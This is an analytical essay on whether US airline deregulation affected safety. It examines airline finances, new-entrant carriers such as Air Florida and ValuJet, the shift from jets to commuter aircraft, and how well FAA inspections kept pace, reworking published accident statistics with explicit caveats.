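Alaska Airlines was profitable when the aircraft crashed, so financial distress does not explain the accident. The crash fits better with a general pressure to keep aircraft flying and out of maintenance. Profitable airlines can face that pressure too, and studies that compare accidents with profits would not detect it.

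Eastern Air Lines is a clearer case of trouble at an airline that was running out of money. It entered bankruptcy in March 1989. In July 1990 a federal grand jury in New York indicted the company and several of its managers, accusing them of falsifying maintenance records to keep aircraft flying. Eastern stopped flying in January 1991 and later pleaded guilty to some of the charges.

This supports the pilots at loss-making airlines who told their union in 1986 that they distrusted the maintenance. It also shows a limit of Rose's method. Eastern was one of the six large airlines at which Rose found no link between profits and accidents. Managers can spend years signing off repairs that nobody did without causing an accident, and until they cause one, their airline's accident record will look the same as an honest airline's.

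### How regulators watch airlines in trouble

The FAA has long accepted that financial trouble is a reason to monitor an airline more closely, but it has struggled to decide when to do so. Groff reports that the agency once kept a list of "distressed carriers" but dropped it because it could not defend the ratings. Credit scores were little help to inspectors because they describe the past and most airlines have poor ones.

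After 2001, the large network airlines lost $37.2 billion in four years, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005). Between 2001 and 2003, five of them cut 9,920 pilots and 12,873 mechanics and closed 42 maintenance facilities. The auditors found that all five had record losses and were making similar changes, but inspectors had increased surveillance only at the three in or near bankruptcy.

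Those inspectors also failed to complete 26 percent of the inspections they had planned for the five airlines in the 2003 fiscal year:

| Airline | Planned inspections | Not completed | Not completed, in areas of known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 617 | 259 | 151 |
| Delta | 582 | 234 | 49 |
| American | 614 | 168 | 78 |
| Northwest | 834 | 147 | 108 |
| US Airways | 894 | 130 | 130 |

More than half of the missed inspections were in areas where inspectors had already identified a risk. Inspectors at several airlines were reluctant to record new risks, because each one would add to a list they could not finish. The financial data easiest for them to consult were out of date. One airline spent seven months in bankruptcy, but the FAA's system did not list it as bankrupt for six of them.

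When the auditors reported in June 2005, no large US passenger airline had had a fatal crash in more than three years, even though this is when crashes should have happened if financial pressure quickly made large airlines dangerous. The auditors thought newer aircraft and better monitoring of flight data might have helped. A crisis can make a fleet safer by leading airlines to retire aircraft, and the five airlines had retired 664 since September 2001.

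FAA inspectors thought that stress and fatigue might have contributed to a series of incidents at one airline, because pilots were flying extra hours to make up for large pay cuts. At another airline, collisions and other mishaps on the ground increased during its bankruptcy. Nobody was killed, but critics have this sort of evidence in mind when they talk about a shrinking safety margin.

In March 2006 the FAA gave its inspectors a system for scoring airlines. For one item, inspectors check whether an airline is putting off optional spending such as training, selling assets such as spare parts, or losing valuable suppliers. An airline doing all three scores 1 or 2 out of 10, and a stable one scores 10. Inspectors add the scores for finances, safety and workforce, and they must begin a formal review of the risks if the total is low.

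A Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane had crashed the previous December, before the system was introduced. Groff concluded that even the older guidance should have led the FAA to watch Chalk's more closely, given its finances and staff turnover. But that guidance did not specify when an inspector had to act, and the inspector for Chalk's took no action. Groff considered the new scoring an improvement but thought that judging the danger from financial stress would remain "largely subjective", because research had not identified any financial measure that reliably predicts accidents.

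Both the scoring system and the earlier practice are designed to find airlines in obvious distress. If Madsen is right, inspectors should also visit airlines that are close to meeting their targets, which bankruptcy filings would not identify.

### Spirit Airlines

Spirit Airlines, a low-cost carrier, is the latest large US airline to fail. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2024, emerged in March 2025, filed again that August and stopped flying on May 2, 2026. GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reports that rising costs hit low-cost carriers harder because they operate on a smaller scale, and that they earn less than their larger rivals from airline credit cards.

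Spirit had no fatal crash during either bankruptcy, but this is weak evidence about the effect of financial pressure on safety. If it made 400,000 flights between the first filing and the closure, and its risk of a fatal accident was twice the US average for 2004 to 2008, it would still have had about an 87 percent chance of having no fatal accident. Inspection findings and repair records from those 18 months would be a better test of whether Spirit's safety margin shrank as its money ran out.

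## Whether new airlines were more dangerous than established ones

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, calculated the death risk per flight on established jet airlines and on new entrants, those that began scheduled interstate service after deregulation. Rose gives their results for 1979 to 1986 as 1 in 11.8 million flights on established carriers and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new entrants. But other economists who compared the two groups over much the same years found no clear difference, and one of them found that the new entrants had fewer accidents.

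Barnett and Higgins thought the new entrants had cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. They seem to have meant how many times safer flying became. The risk on domestic jets fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights to 1 in 7.4 million, which made flying about three times safer. Without the new entrants, it would have fallen to 1 in 11.8 million, which would have made flying nearly five times safer. Measured in deaths, the loss was smaller, because the new entrants made few flights. Without them, the reduction in risk would have been only about a fifth larger.

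Barnett and Higgins's conclusion about the 1978 Act assumes that established carriers would have been just as safe without deregulation. They wrote that hardly anyone believed deregulation had made those airlines safer, but McKenzie called the assumption questionable. The safety gap between new and established airlines does not depend on it.

### Counting accidents and counting deaths

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new entrants with 20 established carriers from 1982 to 1985. Savage reports that they looked at maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near collisions and accidents, and could not show that the new entrants were worse on any of them. The new entrants' accident rate was higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new entrants also seemed to spend relatively more on maintenance, which is evidence against the view that they competed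 by skimping on it, although an airline with old jets may have to spend more.

William Evans, whose study of 105 airlines also looked at profits, got a stronger result. Evans estimated separate effects for new entrants and for established carriers after 1978, and Rose combines them:

accident rate of new entrants ÷ accident rate of established carriers = exp(−1.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.45

Evans found that new entrants had less than half as many accidents per departure as established airlines, other things being equal. The result held whether or not he counted former charter and intrastate airlines as new. He suggested that regulators watch newly certified airlines more closely.

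The studies conflict mostly because they counted different things. Evans, Kanafani and Keeler used total accidents, including those that killed nobody, while Barnett and Higgins used deaths. Oster and Zorn found both patterns in one set of data. On five of six broad safety measures, new entrants did not differ significantly from the largest established carriers, but they had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, against 0.22 for established carriers.

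An airline's total number of accidents may be a poor guide to its risk of a deadly crash. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Barnett and Wang (2000) found that major US airlines with more nonfatal accidents from January 1990 to March 1996 had slightly lower death risks (correlation −0.29). With so few airlines, the negative correlation is probably due to chance, but the result gives no support for using one measure in place of the other.

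Total accidents were also rare. The airlines that Barnett and Higgins called new made roughly 1.7 million flights. At the established carriers' rate of 2.42 accidents per million departures, they would have had about four accidents. If their true rate had been twice as high, a standard test would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting the difference. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that new entrants were equally safe, although it can't explain why Evans found them safer.

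### Three crashes

Only three of the 19 new entrants had a fatal accident, and each had just one. With three crashes and a risk of 1 in 870,000, the new entrants can have made at most 2.6 million flights. At the established carriers' risk of 1 in 11.8 million, that many flights would produce 0.22 crashes with no survivors.

The true number of flights was lower, because one of the three crashes killed hardly anyone. Higgins (1987), in *Airline Safety*, a master's thesis that preceded the joint paper, lists the flights and deaths for 17 new entrants:

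| | Flights, 1979–86 | Passengers killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Florida, January 1982 | 180,286 | 70 of 74 | 0.95 |
| World Airways, January 1982 | 44,562 | 2 of 196 | 0.01 |
| Midwest Express, September 1985 | 11,435 | 31 of 31 | 1.00 |
| The other 14 airlines | 1,436,143 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,672,426 | 103 | 1.96 |

Dividing the flights by the total share killed gives a death risk of 1 in 855,000. Higgins put the established carriers' risk at 1 in 10.6 million, so 1.67 million flights should have brought 0.158 major crashes, meaning crashes that kill nearly everyone aboard. The new entrants had two. If crashes happen independently, the chance of two or more is

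1 − e^(−0.158) × (1 + 0.158) ≈ 0.01

One percent is low enough to take seriously. But the answer depends on which airlines count as new, and researchers disagreed about that. World had flown charters for decades, and Southwest and Air Florida had each flown within a single state. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest (PSA), a California airline with a similar history, as established. They also counted Braniff and Continental as new because both had been through bankruptcy, though they allowed for this in the statistics. Moses and Savage mention the "new" Braniff as an example of the difficulty of deciding which airlines were new.

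Higgins counted an existing airline as new if its traffic had grown at least fivefold. Air Florida qualified because its flights rose from 6,620 in 1977 to 48,318 in 1981. Southwest fell just short, with a 4.8-fold increase from 29,245 to 140,029. The next table shows the results for other thresholds. Its figures for the added airlines are based on the assumption that flights stayed at their 1981 level through 1986.

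| Which airlines and crashes count | Death risk per flight | Major crashes expected | Chance of at least as many as occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Higgins counted them | 1 in 855,000 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Without World Airways | 1 in 837,000 | 0.15 | 1% |
| With Southwest | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.25 | 3% |
| With Southwest, PSA and AirCal | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.35 | 5% |
| Without Air Florida | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.14 | 13% |
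| With Arrow Air's charter crash | 1 in 566,000 | 0.16 | 0.1% |

The last row refers to a crash in Newfoundland in December 1985 that killed 248 American soldiers. Higgins left it out because it was a military charter, not a scheduled flight.

Moving Air Florida alone makes the result statistically insignificant. Still, even in the row most favorable to the new entrants, their risk is more than five times that of the established carriers. New entrants as a group were probably more dangerous in the 1980s, but two major crashes are too few to establish by how much.

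The group's figure is not a reliable guide to any single airline in it. Fourteen of the 17 had no passenger deaths, and Higgins wrote that the data could not show whether the airlines were equally safe. Rates for single small airlines are close to meaningless. World's two accidents in the early 1980s gave it a rate of more than 51 accidents per million departures, while the next highest rate among the large airlines in Rose's data was 12.5.

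### The second wave

Many of the first new entrants failed or merged in the 1980s, and another group started in the early 1990s. Barnett and Wang compared death risks over both decades:

| | 1977–86 | 1987–96 | Both decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large established carriers | 1 in 10.5 million | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 8 million |
| Established regional jet airlines, including Southwest | 1 in 3 million | no deaths | 1 in 10 million |
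| New entrants | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 1.5 million |

In the second decade, new entrants made 3 million flights and had one fatal accident, the ValuJet crash of 1996. Established carriers had 15 in more than 52 million flights. Barnett and Wang estimated that if new entrants were equally safe, they would still have had a more than 25 percent chance of at least one fatal accident, so they found no convincing evidence of a difference. USAir, an established carrier, had a death risk of 1 in 2.5 million in those years, which was worse than that of the new entrants. They thought this could also be bad luck, because USAir had been much safer than its peers in the previous decade.

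The gap is easier to dismiss when each decade is considered separately. Over both decades, the new entrants had three major crashes in about 4.7 million flights. At the large established carriers' crash rate, the expected number would be about 0.6. If the two groups were equally safe, the chance of three or more crashes would be about 2 percent. If Air Florida is not counted as a new entrant, that leaves two crashes, and the chance of two or more would be about 11 percent.

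In *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) tried to learn more from the scarce data by measuring how often each airline had a life-threatening event and how well it recovered. They found that established carriers were not demonstrably safer than new entrants from 1983 to 2002. Starting in 1983 helps the new entrants because it excludes the Air Florida and World crashes of the previous year. The period also includes years in which surviving new entrants had time to mature.

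Savage used events that happen more often, for the years 1991 to 1995:

| Events per 100,000 departures | Established carriers | Large commuter airlines | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 5.05 | 2.38 | 7.59 |
| Near collisions in the air | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| Pilot deviations | 2.46 | 0.19 | 1.48 |

A pilot deviation is a breach of an air traffic rule or instruction. All the differences between groups were statistically significant. The new entrants made about 145,000 departures a year, which at their rate works out to about 55 accidents and incidents in five years, compared with 37 at the established carriers' rate.

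Savage called this a quick analysis and thought a more careful study would probably find recent new entrants less safe. But the evidence is mixed. New entrants had fewer pilot deviations than established carriers, near collisions depend partly on how crowded the airspace is, and airlines differ in how fully they report incidents.

By this time Savage's established group included Southwest, America West and Midwest Express, while the new group included ValuJet and Kiwi. This grouping is a fair test of whether young airlines are more dangerous, but it doesn't work well for judging open entry as a policy, because every new entrant that succeeds eventually moves into the established group and improves its average.

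Savage also cites a 1996 GAO report, which found that jet airlines with less than five years' experience had more incidents and more FAA enforcement actions than older ones. The enforcement figures are harder to interpret. If Evans is right that regulators watch new airlines more closely, they will catch more violations there even if new airlines commit no more than established ones.

To turn the difference into deaths, Savage assumed that new entrants had an accident rate 50 percent higher than established carriers, and used the same average death rate as in the estimate for airlines in bankruptcy:

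0.145 × 17.7 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 extra deaths a year

Barnett and Wang's figures for both decades suggest a fivefold death risk, which would make the estimate about 10 a year. Even the larger estimate is modest because new entrants carried so little of the traffic.

### Air Florida and ValuJet

Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm on January 13, 1982. The Boeing 737 hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people, four of them in vehicles on the bridge. The crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off, so ice blocked the probes that measure thrust and the instruments showed more power than the engines were producing. Snow and ice on the wings also contributed to the crash. The first officer said the readings looked wrong, but the captain continued the takeoff.

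The NTSB blamed these decisions and listed the crew's limited experience of flying jets in winter as a contributing factor. It linked that inexperience to Air Florida's rapid growth, which had made pilots captains sooner than was normal in the industry. The NTSB thought this captain had missed the experience a pilot usually gains as a first officer. Of the accidents in this debate, this one comes closest to showing how open entry could kill people. It fits Oster and Zorn's finding that new entrants had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million departures, compared with 0.16 for the largest established carriers.

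ValuJet grew even faster, from two DC-9s when it began flying in October 1993 to about 50 aircraft when Flight 592 crashed in the Everglades on May 11, 1996, killing all 110 people aboard. It kept costs down by flying old jets and hiring other companies to do its heavy maintenance. One of these, SabreTech, had removed old oxygen generators from aircraft that ValuJet was refitting. The generators make oxygen through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech's workers packed them without the safety caps that keep them from going off, and the shipping papers described them as empty. ValuJet loaded the boxes into the forward cargo hold, where at least one generator started a fire.

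The NTSB identified three failures in the finding that Barnett and Wang quote. SabreTech did not prepare, pack and identify the generators properly, ValuJet did not properly oversee its contractor, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. ValuJet stopped flying in June under an agreement with the FAA, which later changed how it inspected new airlines. The airline resumed a smaller schedule at the end of September and took the name AirTran the next year.

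An established carrier could have hired the same contractor, and its DC-9s could legally have had the same unprotected holds. ValuJet's own failure was not supervising the contractor properly. A company that grows from two aircraft to 50 in under three years has to expand its supervision just as quickly, and if it contracts out the work, it has fewer employees who would notice a mistake.

### Inexperience, growth and low cost

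Critics tended to run these three explanations together because Air Florida and ValuJet fitted all of them. Other airlines separate them better.

Southwest is the strongest evidence that low cost alone does not make an airline dangerous. It began flying within Texas in 1971, expanded across the country after deregulation and became one of the largest US airlines while keeping its costs low. In 2005 a Southwest jet ran off a runway in Chicago and killed a child in a car, but no passenger died in an accident on the airline until April 2018, when debris from a failed engine broke a window and a woman was killed. By then Southwest had made well over 20 million flights. At the death risk Barnett and Higgins found for new entrants, it would have had more than 20 crashes with no survivors.

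America West and JetBlue also grew large without a fatal crash in their early years. But Midwest Express, which competed on comfort with wide seats and good meals, had one of the three fatal accidents. An airline can keep its costs low by filling its aircraft, turning them around quickly and paying lower wages, without putting off repairs.

Rapid growth is a better-supported explanation, chiefly because of the NTSB's account of the Air Florida captain. However, many airlines that grew fast did not crash. People Express went from 14,862 flights in 1981 to 142,834 in 1985, and had made about 523,000 in total by the end of 1986 without a passenger death. This record is only weak evidence that it was safer than other new entrants, because an airline with their average risk would have had a 55 percent chance of matching it. Midwest Express crashed in 1985 without having grown explosively. It made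 only 4,701 flights that year.

Inexperience is the explanation with the most statistical support. Rose found that airlines with more experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but that experience made little or no difference to total accidents. Studies of new entrants found the same pattern, and Rose's data also included established carriers. GAO's comparison of airlines under five years old also supports this explanation.

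Growth and inexperience are hard to separate, because an airline that doubles in size every year has many pilots and mechanics who are new to their jobs, even if the company is old. Southwest flew short routes within Texas for seven years before it could expand across state lines. Air Florida also started within one state, but its flights grew sevenfold in four years while its captains were still learning to fly jets in snow.

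## Whether replacing jets with commuter aircraft raised the risk

Under economic regulation, airlines flew to many small towns at a loss because the CAB would not let them stop. After 1978 they could leave, but the deregulation Act, *Public Law 95-504* (1978), required them to give a town 90 days' notice before cutting service below the guaranteed minimum. Commuter airlines took over many of these routes, mostly using propeller aircraft with fewer than 20 seats. Savage estimates that commuter flying was then at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet airline.

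Deregulation sped up the shift from large airlines to commuter airlines in small towns, but large airlines had been leaving those towns since long before the Act. GAO's *Safety Standards On Small Passenger Aircraft* (1984) describes how airliners became too large for small airports and markets after 1945. Air taxis, which fly on demand, filled some of the gap. In the mid-1960s manufacturers began to offer turboprops (propeller aircraft driven by a gas turbine) with 10 to 19 seats, and scheduled commuter airlines developed around these aircraft.

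The safety of commuter airlines was also a political issue. Oster (2012) recalls in *Airline Safety After Deregulation* that many small towns' representatives had opposed deregulation because they saw service by a large airline as a mark of status, and that some later used commuter safety to argue for reversing it. Langhorne Bond, the FAA administrator, told a 1980 meeting on commuter safety that the industry's accidents "add up to a safety record that is unacceptable".

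### Correcting the comparison

Measuring deaths per passenger-mile made commuter airlines look worse compared with jets, because the average jet flight was about six times as long. The figures behind the often-repeated claim that commuter airlines were 10 to 30 times as dangerous as the jets they replaced came from this measure.

Oster and Zorn found that from 1979 to 1985 commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, a little over three times the rate of 0.38 for the largest established jet airlines.

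But the airlines that replaced jets were usually among the largest commuters. Oster and Zorn looked at 60 routes serving 55 towns where commuter airlines had replaced jets. On 55 of the routes, the new airline was either one of the 20 largest commuters or one of the 50 largest that sold its flights jointly with a major airline. The 20 largest had 0.67 deaths per million boardings, about half the rate for all commuters.

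The jets had also stopped more often on the way. Between a small town and its nearest major hub, they made an average of 0.59 intermediate stops in 1978, while the commuters made 0.30 in 1986. Each stop adds a landing and a takeoff. Rose multiplied the death rates by the number of takeoffs per trip:

jets: 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips

large commuters: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips

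On these figures, a passenger who moved from a jet to a large commuter airline faced about 44 percent more risk, not six times as much.

The commuter airlines ran 6.29 flights each weekday on the average route, compared with 2.88 before, and the better schedule attracted some people who used to drive. Oster and Zorn estimated the risk of driving at 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million passenger trips, assuming a 150-mile drive to the hub with an average of 1.5 people in the car. This was more than twice the risk of flying on a commuter airline. Each driver who switched to the commuter airline would therefore offset the added risk to about four or five former jet passengers.

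### How well the correction holds up

Adjusting for stops slightly favors the commuters. Airlines count a passenger as boarding once even if the aircraft lands twice on the way, so the jets' rate of 0.38 already includes some of the danger from intermediate stops. Multiplying it by 1.59 counts part of that danger again. The commuter rate has the same problem to a lesser degree, because fewer commuter flights made several stops. Without the adjustment, the commuters' risk was about 1.8 times the jets'.

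The choice of jet airlines for the comparison matters much more. On 45 of the 60 routes, the jets had belonged to local service airlines, which the CAB began licensing in 1944 to serve smaller places. These airlines had 0.65 deaths per million boardings in 1970–78 but 0.01 in 1979–85. The table compares the large commuters' 0.87 with several possible figures for the jets.

| Jet airlines used for comparison | Deaths per million boardings | Deaths per million trips | Large commuters' relative risk |
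|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, 1979–85 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.4 times |
| Local service, 1970–78 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.8 times |
| Local service, 1979–85 | 0.01 | 0.02 | dozens of times |
| Both groups together, 1979–85 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.8 times |

Oster and Zorn stressed the second row, in which passengers were about as safe as before. But the effect of deregulation depends on how safe jets would have been on these routes in the 1980s, and jets were getting safer. The result in the third row is probably mostly luck, since the local service airlines had as many fatal accidents per departure as the largest airlines did in those years. The last row seems the fairest comparison.

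Even that comparison may overstate the danger of flying on commuter airlines, because some of the danger came from their routes. GAO reports a forecast that by 1986, 99 percent of the airports served only by large airlines would have full instrument landing systems, compared with 63 percent of those served only by commuter airlines. A jet flying into a poorly equipped airport would also have been at more risk than the average jet. Rose points out that if most of the difference lay in the routes, changing the airline would hardly affect the risk. But the commuter airlines in the Allegheny (later USAir) system matched the jets' safety record in the 1970s, and Rose doubts that their routes and equipment alone explain that record.

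There is less evidence on towns that lost all their flights, since the 55 towns Oster and Zorn studied all got replacement service. Savage cites a GAO finding that departures from small communities rose by 50 percent between 1978 and 1995, and that these communities had fewer nonstop destinations but many more they could reach with one connection. Some towns could still have lost all service even though the average rose. If their residents drove to the hub instead, they took on more risk than they would have on a commuter flight.

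### New rules and new aircraft

The FAA rewrote the commuter rules in 1978. It raised pilot qualifications to roughly the level required for jet airlines, required more detailed maintenance procedures and better training, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for a commuter flight. It tightened the rules most for aircraft with 10 to 30 seats and made only moderate changes for those with nine or fewer, which still made up 44 percent of the commuter fleet in 1982.

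It is unclear whether deregulation led to these rules. FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995) describes them as a response to the Act. Oster calls them the end of an effort the FAA began in the early 1970s for unrelated reasons. If Oster is right, commuter flying would have become safer anyway, so defenders of deregulation can't count the improvement as a benefit.

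The improvement was large. Oster gives these passenger deaths per million boardings:

| Commuter airlines, by size | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 21st to 50th | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| All commuters | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

The overall rate halved after 1978, but the 20 largest airlines hardly improved. Oster and Zorn took this as evidence that the rules had worked, because the largest airlines were already doing most of what the FAA now required. Deaths from equipment failure fell by two-thirds and deaths from pilot error by almost 90 percent, which is also consistent with the rules having worked, since they covered both maintenance and pilots.

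Savage gives most of the credit to the aircraft. Piston engines have far more moving parts than turbines and are harder to maintain. In 1978 about three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines, and by 1994 nearly three-quarters were turboprops. Over the same years, the share of passenger-miles flown in aircraft with at least 20 seats rose from about 20 percent to 80 percent. Larger aircraft had much better records even under the new rules, as GAO found for commuter flights in 1980–82:

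| Seats | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 2.00 |
| 10–19 | 0.87 |
| 20–30 | 0.56 |
| 31 or more | 0.14 |

The timing suggests that the rule changes did more than larger aircraft to reduce commuter accidents, because four years is a short time to replace a fleet. In GAO's annual figures, which use a lower estimate of hours flown, the commuter accident rate fell from 3.83 per 100,000 hours in 1977 to 1.72 in 1982. The rate for air taxis, which mostly flew aircraft with nine or fewer seats and so faced milder rule changes, rose from 4.78 to 5.09. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, though, because commuters were probably also moving to larger aircraft faster than air taxis were.

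The death rate at the 20 largest commuters fell by more than 80 percent between 1979–85 and 1986–88. The 1978 rules are a poor explanation for this second decline, because those airlines had been meeting them for years. Oster notes that the airlines' equipment was improving by then. The rules therefore probably account for most of the first decline and the aircraft for most of the second, although three years is not much data. Savage adds that airlines bought the larger aircraft because traffic had grown, which would make part of the second decline a result of deregulation.

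### "One level of safety"

GAO concluded in 1984 that passengers in the smallest aircraft were not getting the equal safety that Congress had called for in 1978. For example, a twin-engine aircraft with 20 or more seats had to be able to clear obstacles after losing an engine on takeoff, but one with nine seats did not. The FAA replied that the strictest standards would ruin the operators financially. It had not estimated what stricter standards would cost or how many accidents they might prevent.

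A run of crashes in the early 1990s revived the issue. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) counted 14 fatal accidents on scheduled commuter flights and commuter training flights in the 26 months to January 1994, which killed 56 people. Commuter airlines' accident rate per departure in 1993 was a quarter of its 1980 level, but still twice that of domestic Part 121 carriers. Congress held hearings in February 1994, and the NTSB began a study the same month. Its staff interviewed managers, pilots, flight attendants and mechanics at 21 commuter airlines.

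The staff found that many airlines routinely scheduled pilots for reduced rest, as short as eight hours, which the FAA had meant for unexpected delays. Commuter airlines, unlike Part 121 carriers, did not need a licensed dispatcher to authorize each flight. Their pilots might have 15 minutes or less on the ground to work out fuel and weight while overseeing baggage and boarding. Few of the airlines fully trained pilots to work as a crew.

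Passengers seldom knew that different rules applied to commuter flights. Under code-sharing, a major airline sells seats on a commuter partner's flight as its own, and the partner often paints its aircraft to match. Those who wanted to end the difference in rules used the slogan "one level of safety". In November 1994 the NTSB recommended applying Part 121 to all scheduled flights on aircraft with 20 or more seats, and to those on aircraft with 10 to 19 seats wherever possible. Two weeks later an American Eagle turboprop crashed at Raleigh-Durham, killing 15 people.

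The FAA proposed a rule in March 1995 and issued it that December. The rule moved scheduled passenger flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, and in jets of any size, to Part 121. It took practical effect in 1997. FlightGlobal reported that many regional airlines would have to add weather radar, safety officers, licensed dispatchers and standard de-icing programs. The FAA adapted some Part 121 requirements to suit smaller aircraft.

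Opponents could point out that Part 121 did not guarantee safety. AVweb lists 25 deaths on Part 135 commuter flights in 1994, but 68 in a single crash that year at Roselawn, Indiana, of an American Eagle turboprop already flying under Part 121. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the FAA had not calculated the rule's effect on overall safety. The objection has some merit, because a rule that raises fares or ends a service can lead passengers to drive instead.

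Accident rates after 1997 do not isolate the rule's effect on safety, because the rule also changed which aircraft each set of figures covers. The scheduled airlines left under Part 135 flew mostly the smallest aircraft, which already had the worst record, so their average accident rate could rise without any airline becoming less safe. Oster wrote in 2012 that small commuters and air taxis were still more dangerous than other airlines.

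The larger commuter airlines, which came to call themselves regional airlines, replaced many turboprops with small jets, and some took over routes that major airlines had flown with larger jets. Oster's short-term concern about regional airlines was inexperienced pilots, an issue that the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, had brought back to public attention.

### Savage's estimate of the deaths

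Savage estimated how many people died between 1980 and 1996 because they flew on a Part 135 carrier instead of a Part 121 carrier:

extra deaths = boardings moved × (Part 135 death risk − Part 121 death risk)

The Part 121 risk includes an extra 22 percent for the jets' additional stops. For the early 1980s Savage assumed that 8.5 million boardings a year had moved, which gives

8.5 million × (1.15 − 0.17) per million ≈ 8 extra deaths a year

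For later years, I made a low and a high estimate. The low estimate holds the number of boardings moved to commuter aircraft at 8.5 million, and the annual death toll falls to 5 in the late 1980s and 3 in the 1990s as commuter flying gets safer. The high estimate assumes that without deregulation, Part 135 carriers would have kept their mid-1970s market share of 0.5 percent. The number of boardings moved then grows to 20 million, and the annual toll stays between 7 and 9. Over the 17 years, the total is between 89 and 136 deaths, or 5.2 to 8 a year, which is more than half of the 9 to 12 deaths a year that Savage attributed to deregulation as a whole.

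The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that everyone who moved to commuter aircraft had flown on jets, although some had been driving, and the high version also assumes that large airlines would have stopped leaving small towns without deregulation. It also uses the death rate for all Part 135 carriers. With Oster and Zorn's rate for the 20 largest commuters, the estimate would be about 4 extra deaths a year in the early 1980s. By 1986–88 those airlines' rate was 0.12, below the 0.27 that Savage used for the jets, so there would be no extra deaths.

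However, Savage's commuter death rate for 1985–89 is more than twice Oster's for 1986–88. The periods differ, and Oster and Zorn's data left out Alaska and Hawaii, where commuter airlines often flew in harsher conditions.

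## Whether inspectors kept up with new airlines and contracted maintenance

FAA inspectors had to certify commuter airlines, pilots and aircraft under the commuter rules of 1978 while also certifying the dozens of new jet airlines that deregulation brought. Savage reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, and cites a calculation by O'Brien that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5.

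If both figures cover the same airlines, the FAA had roughly 240 inspectors for them in 1978 and 220 in 1985. The agency had been cutting staff since the early 1970s and continued until January 1984, but the ratio fell mostly because the number of airlines grew. The ratio overstates the strain on inspectors in one respect, because many of the new airlines had only a few aircraft. But a new airline takes more work than an established one, since inspectors have to check its manuals, training and managers before it can fly.

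When inspectors are short of time, they tend to put certification ahead of routine inspections, because applicants complain about delays and nobody complains about a missed inspection. That is probably why routine checks on existing airlines mostly went undone, as John Kern conceded. The FAA changed course in 1984 with a series of major safety audits, which led to large fines against some of the best-known airlines.

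### Thin inspection without more accidents

Savage thinks surveillance between 1978 and 1984 was "clearly out of line with the needs of the market", yet finds nothing unusual in the accident data. If safety depends mainly on the regulator, accidents should have risen in those years, but they did not.

One possible reason is that accidents were too few to reveal a rise of less than about a third. The five crashes that Lauber linked to poor checks on pilot training are consistent with a rise that small. Savage also suspects luck, because no airline on the verge of closing had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s. He doubts anyone can ever establish how close the country came to a higher accident rate.

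The missing inspections might not have achieved much, which would weaken the third group's case. In a 2005 review, GAO said it had found throughout the 1990s that the FAA's routine inspections were ineffective at identifying serious safety problems. If inspectors were no better at this around 1980, neither skipping visits nor hiring more inspectors to make the same visits would have affected safety much.

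The fines imposed from 1984 onward are a problem for defenders of deregulation, though, because well-known airlines had been breaking maintenance rules while accident rates were falling.

### From counting inspections to looking for risk

From 1985, the FAA worked from an annual list of inspections, such as checks of parked aircraft and visits to watch maintenance. A committee set the minimum number for each airline, and local inspectors then added others based on what they knew about it.

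GAO found that inspectors left critical inspections undone and often failed to make sure that airlines had fixed the problems inspectors found. The FAA also had no method for estimating which airlines were most at risk, so an office could complete every inspection on its list and still miss an airline that was getting into trouble. According to Savage, by 1996 GAO had published 31 reports critical of the FAA's inspection programs in about eleven years.

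After the ValuJet crash, the FAA turned to a method engineers call system safety. Under its new Air Transportation Oversight System, inspectors continually evaluate all of an airline's operations, look for weaknesses that could lead to an accident, and concentrate on those. By 2005 the system had about 585 inspectors and covered 16 airlines, including the seven big network airlines. That is an average of about 37 inspectors per airline, compared with O'Brien's figure of 1.5 in 1985, but the 16 were mostly very large airlines, and the two counts may not include the same kinds of inspector.

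The other 99 passenger airlines stayed on the annual list, even though their traffic grew from 122 million passengers in 2002 to about 200 million in 2004. In 2002 the FAA gave their inspectors a second program, in which teams met periodically to review past findings and add inspections where they saw a risk. But from 2002 to 2004, 77 percent of the required inspections at the 25 largest of these airlines came from the list, because FAA guidance required inspectors to finish it by the end of the year but let them put off the added inspections until the next year. An inspector who ran out of time would therefore postpone the inspections that had been added to address a specific risk.

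The roughly 1,100 inspectors who covered these airlines had little time for them because they also covered some 5,200 repair stations and 625,000 pilots, or nearly five repair stations and more than 550 pilots per inspector. Officials in 11 of the 13 field offices that GAO contacted said they were short of inspectors. Inspectors also fell behind under the new system for the large airlines, failing to complete a quarter of the inspections planned at five of them in 2003.

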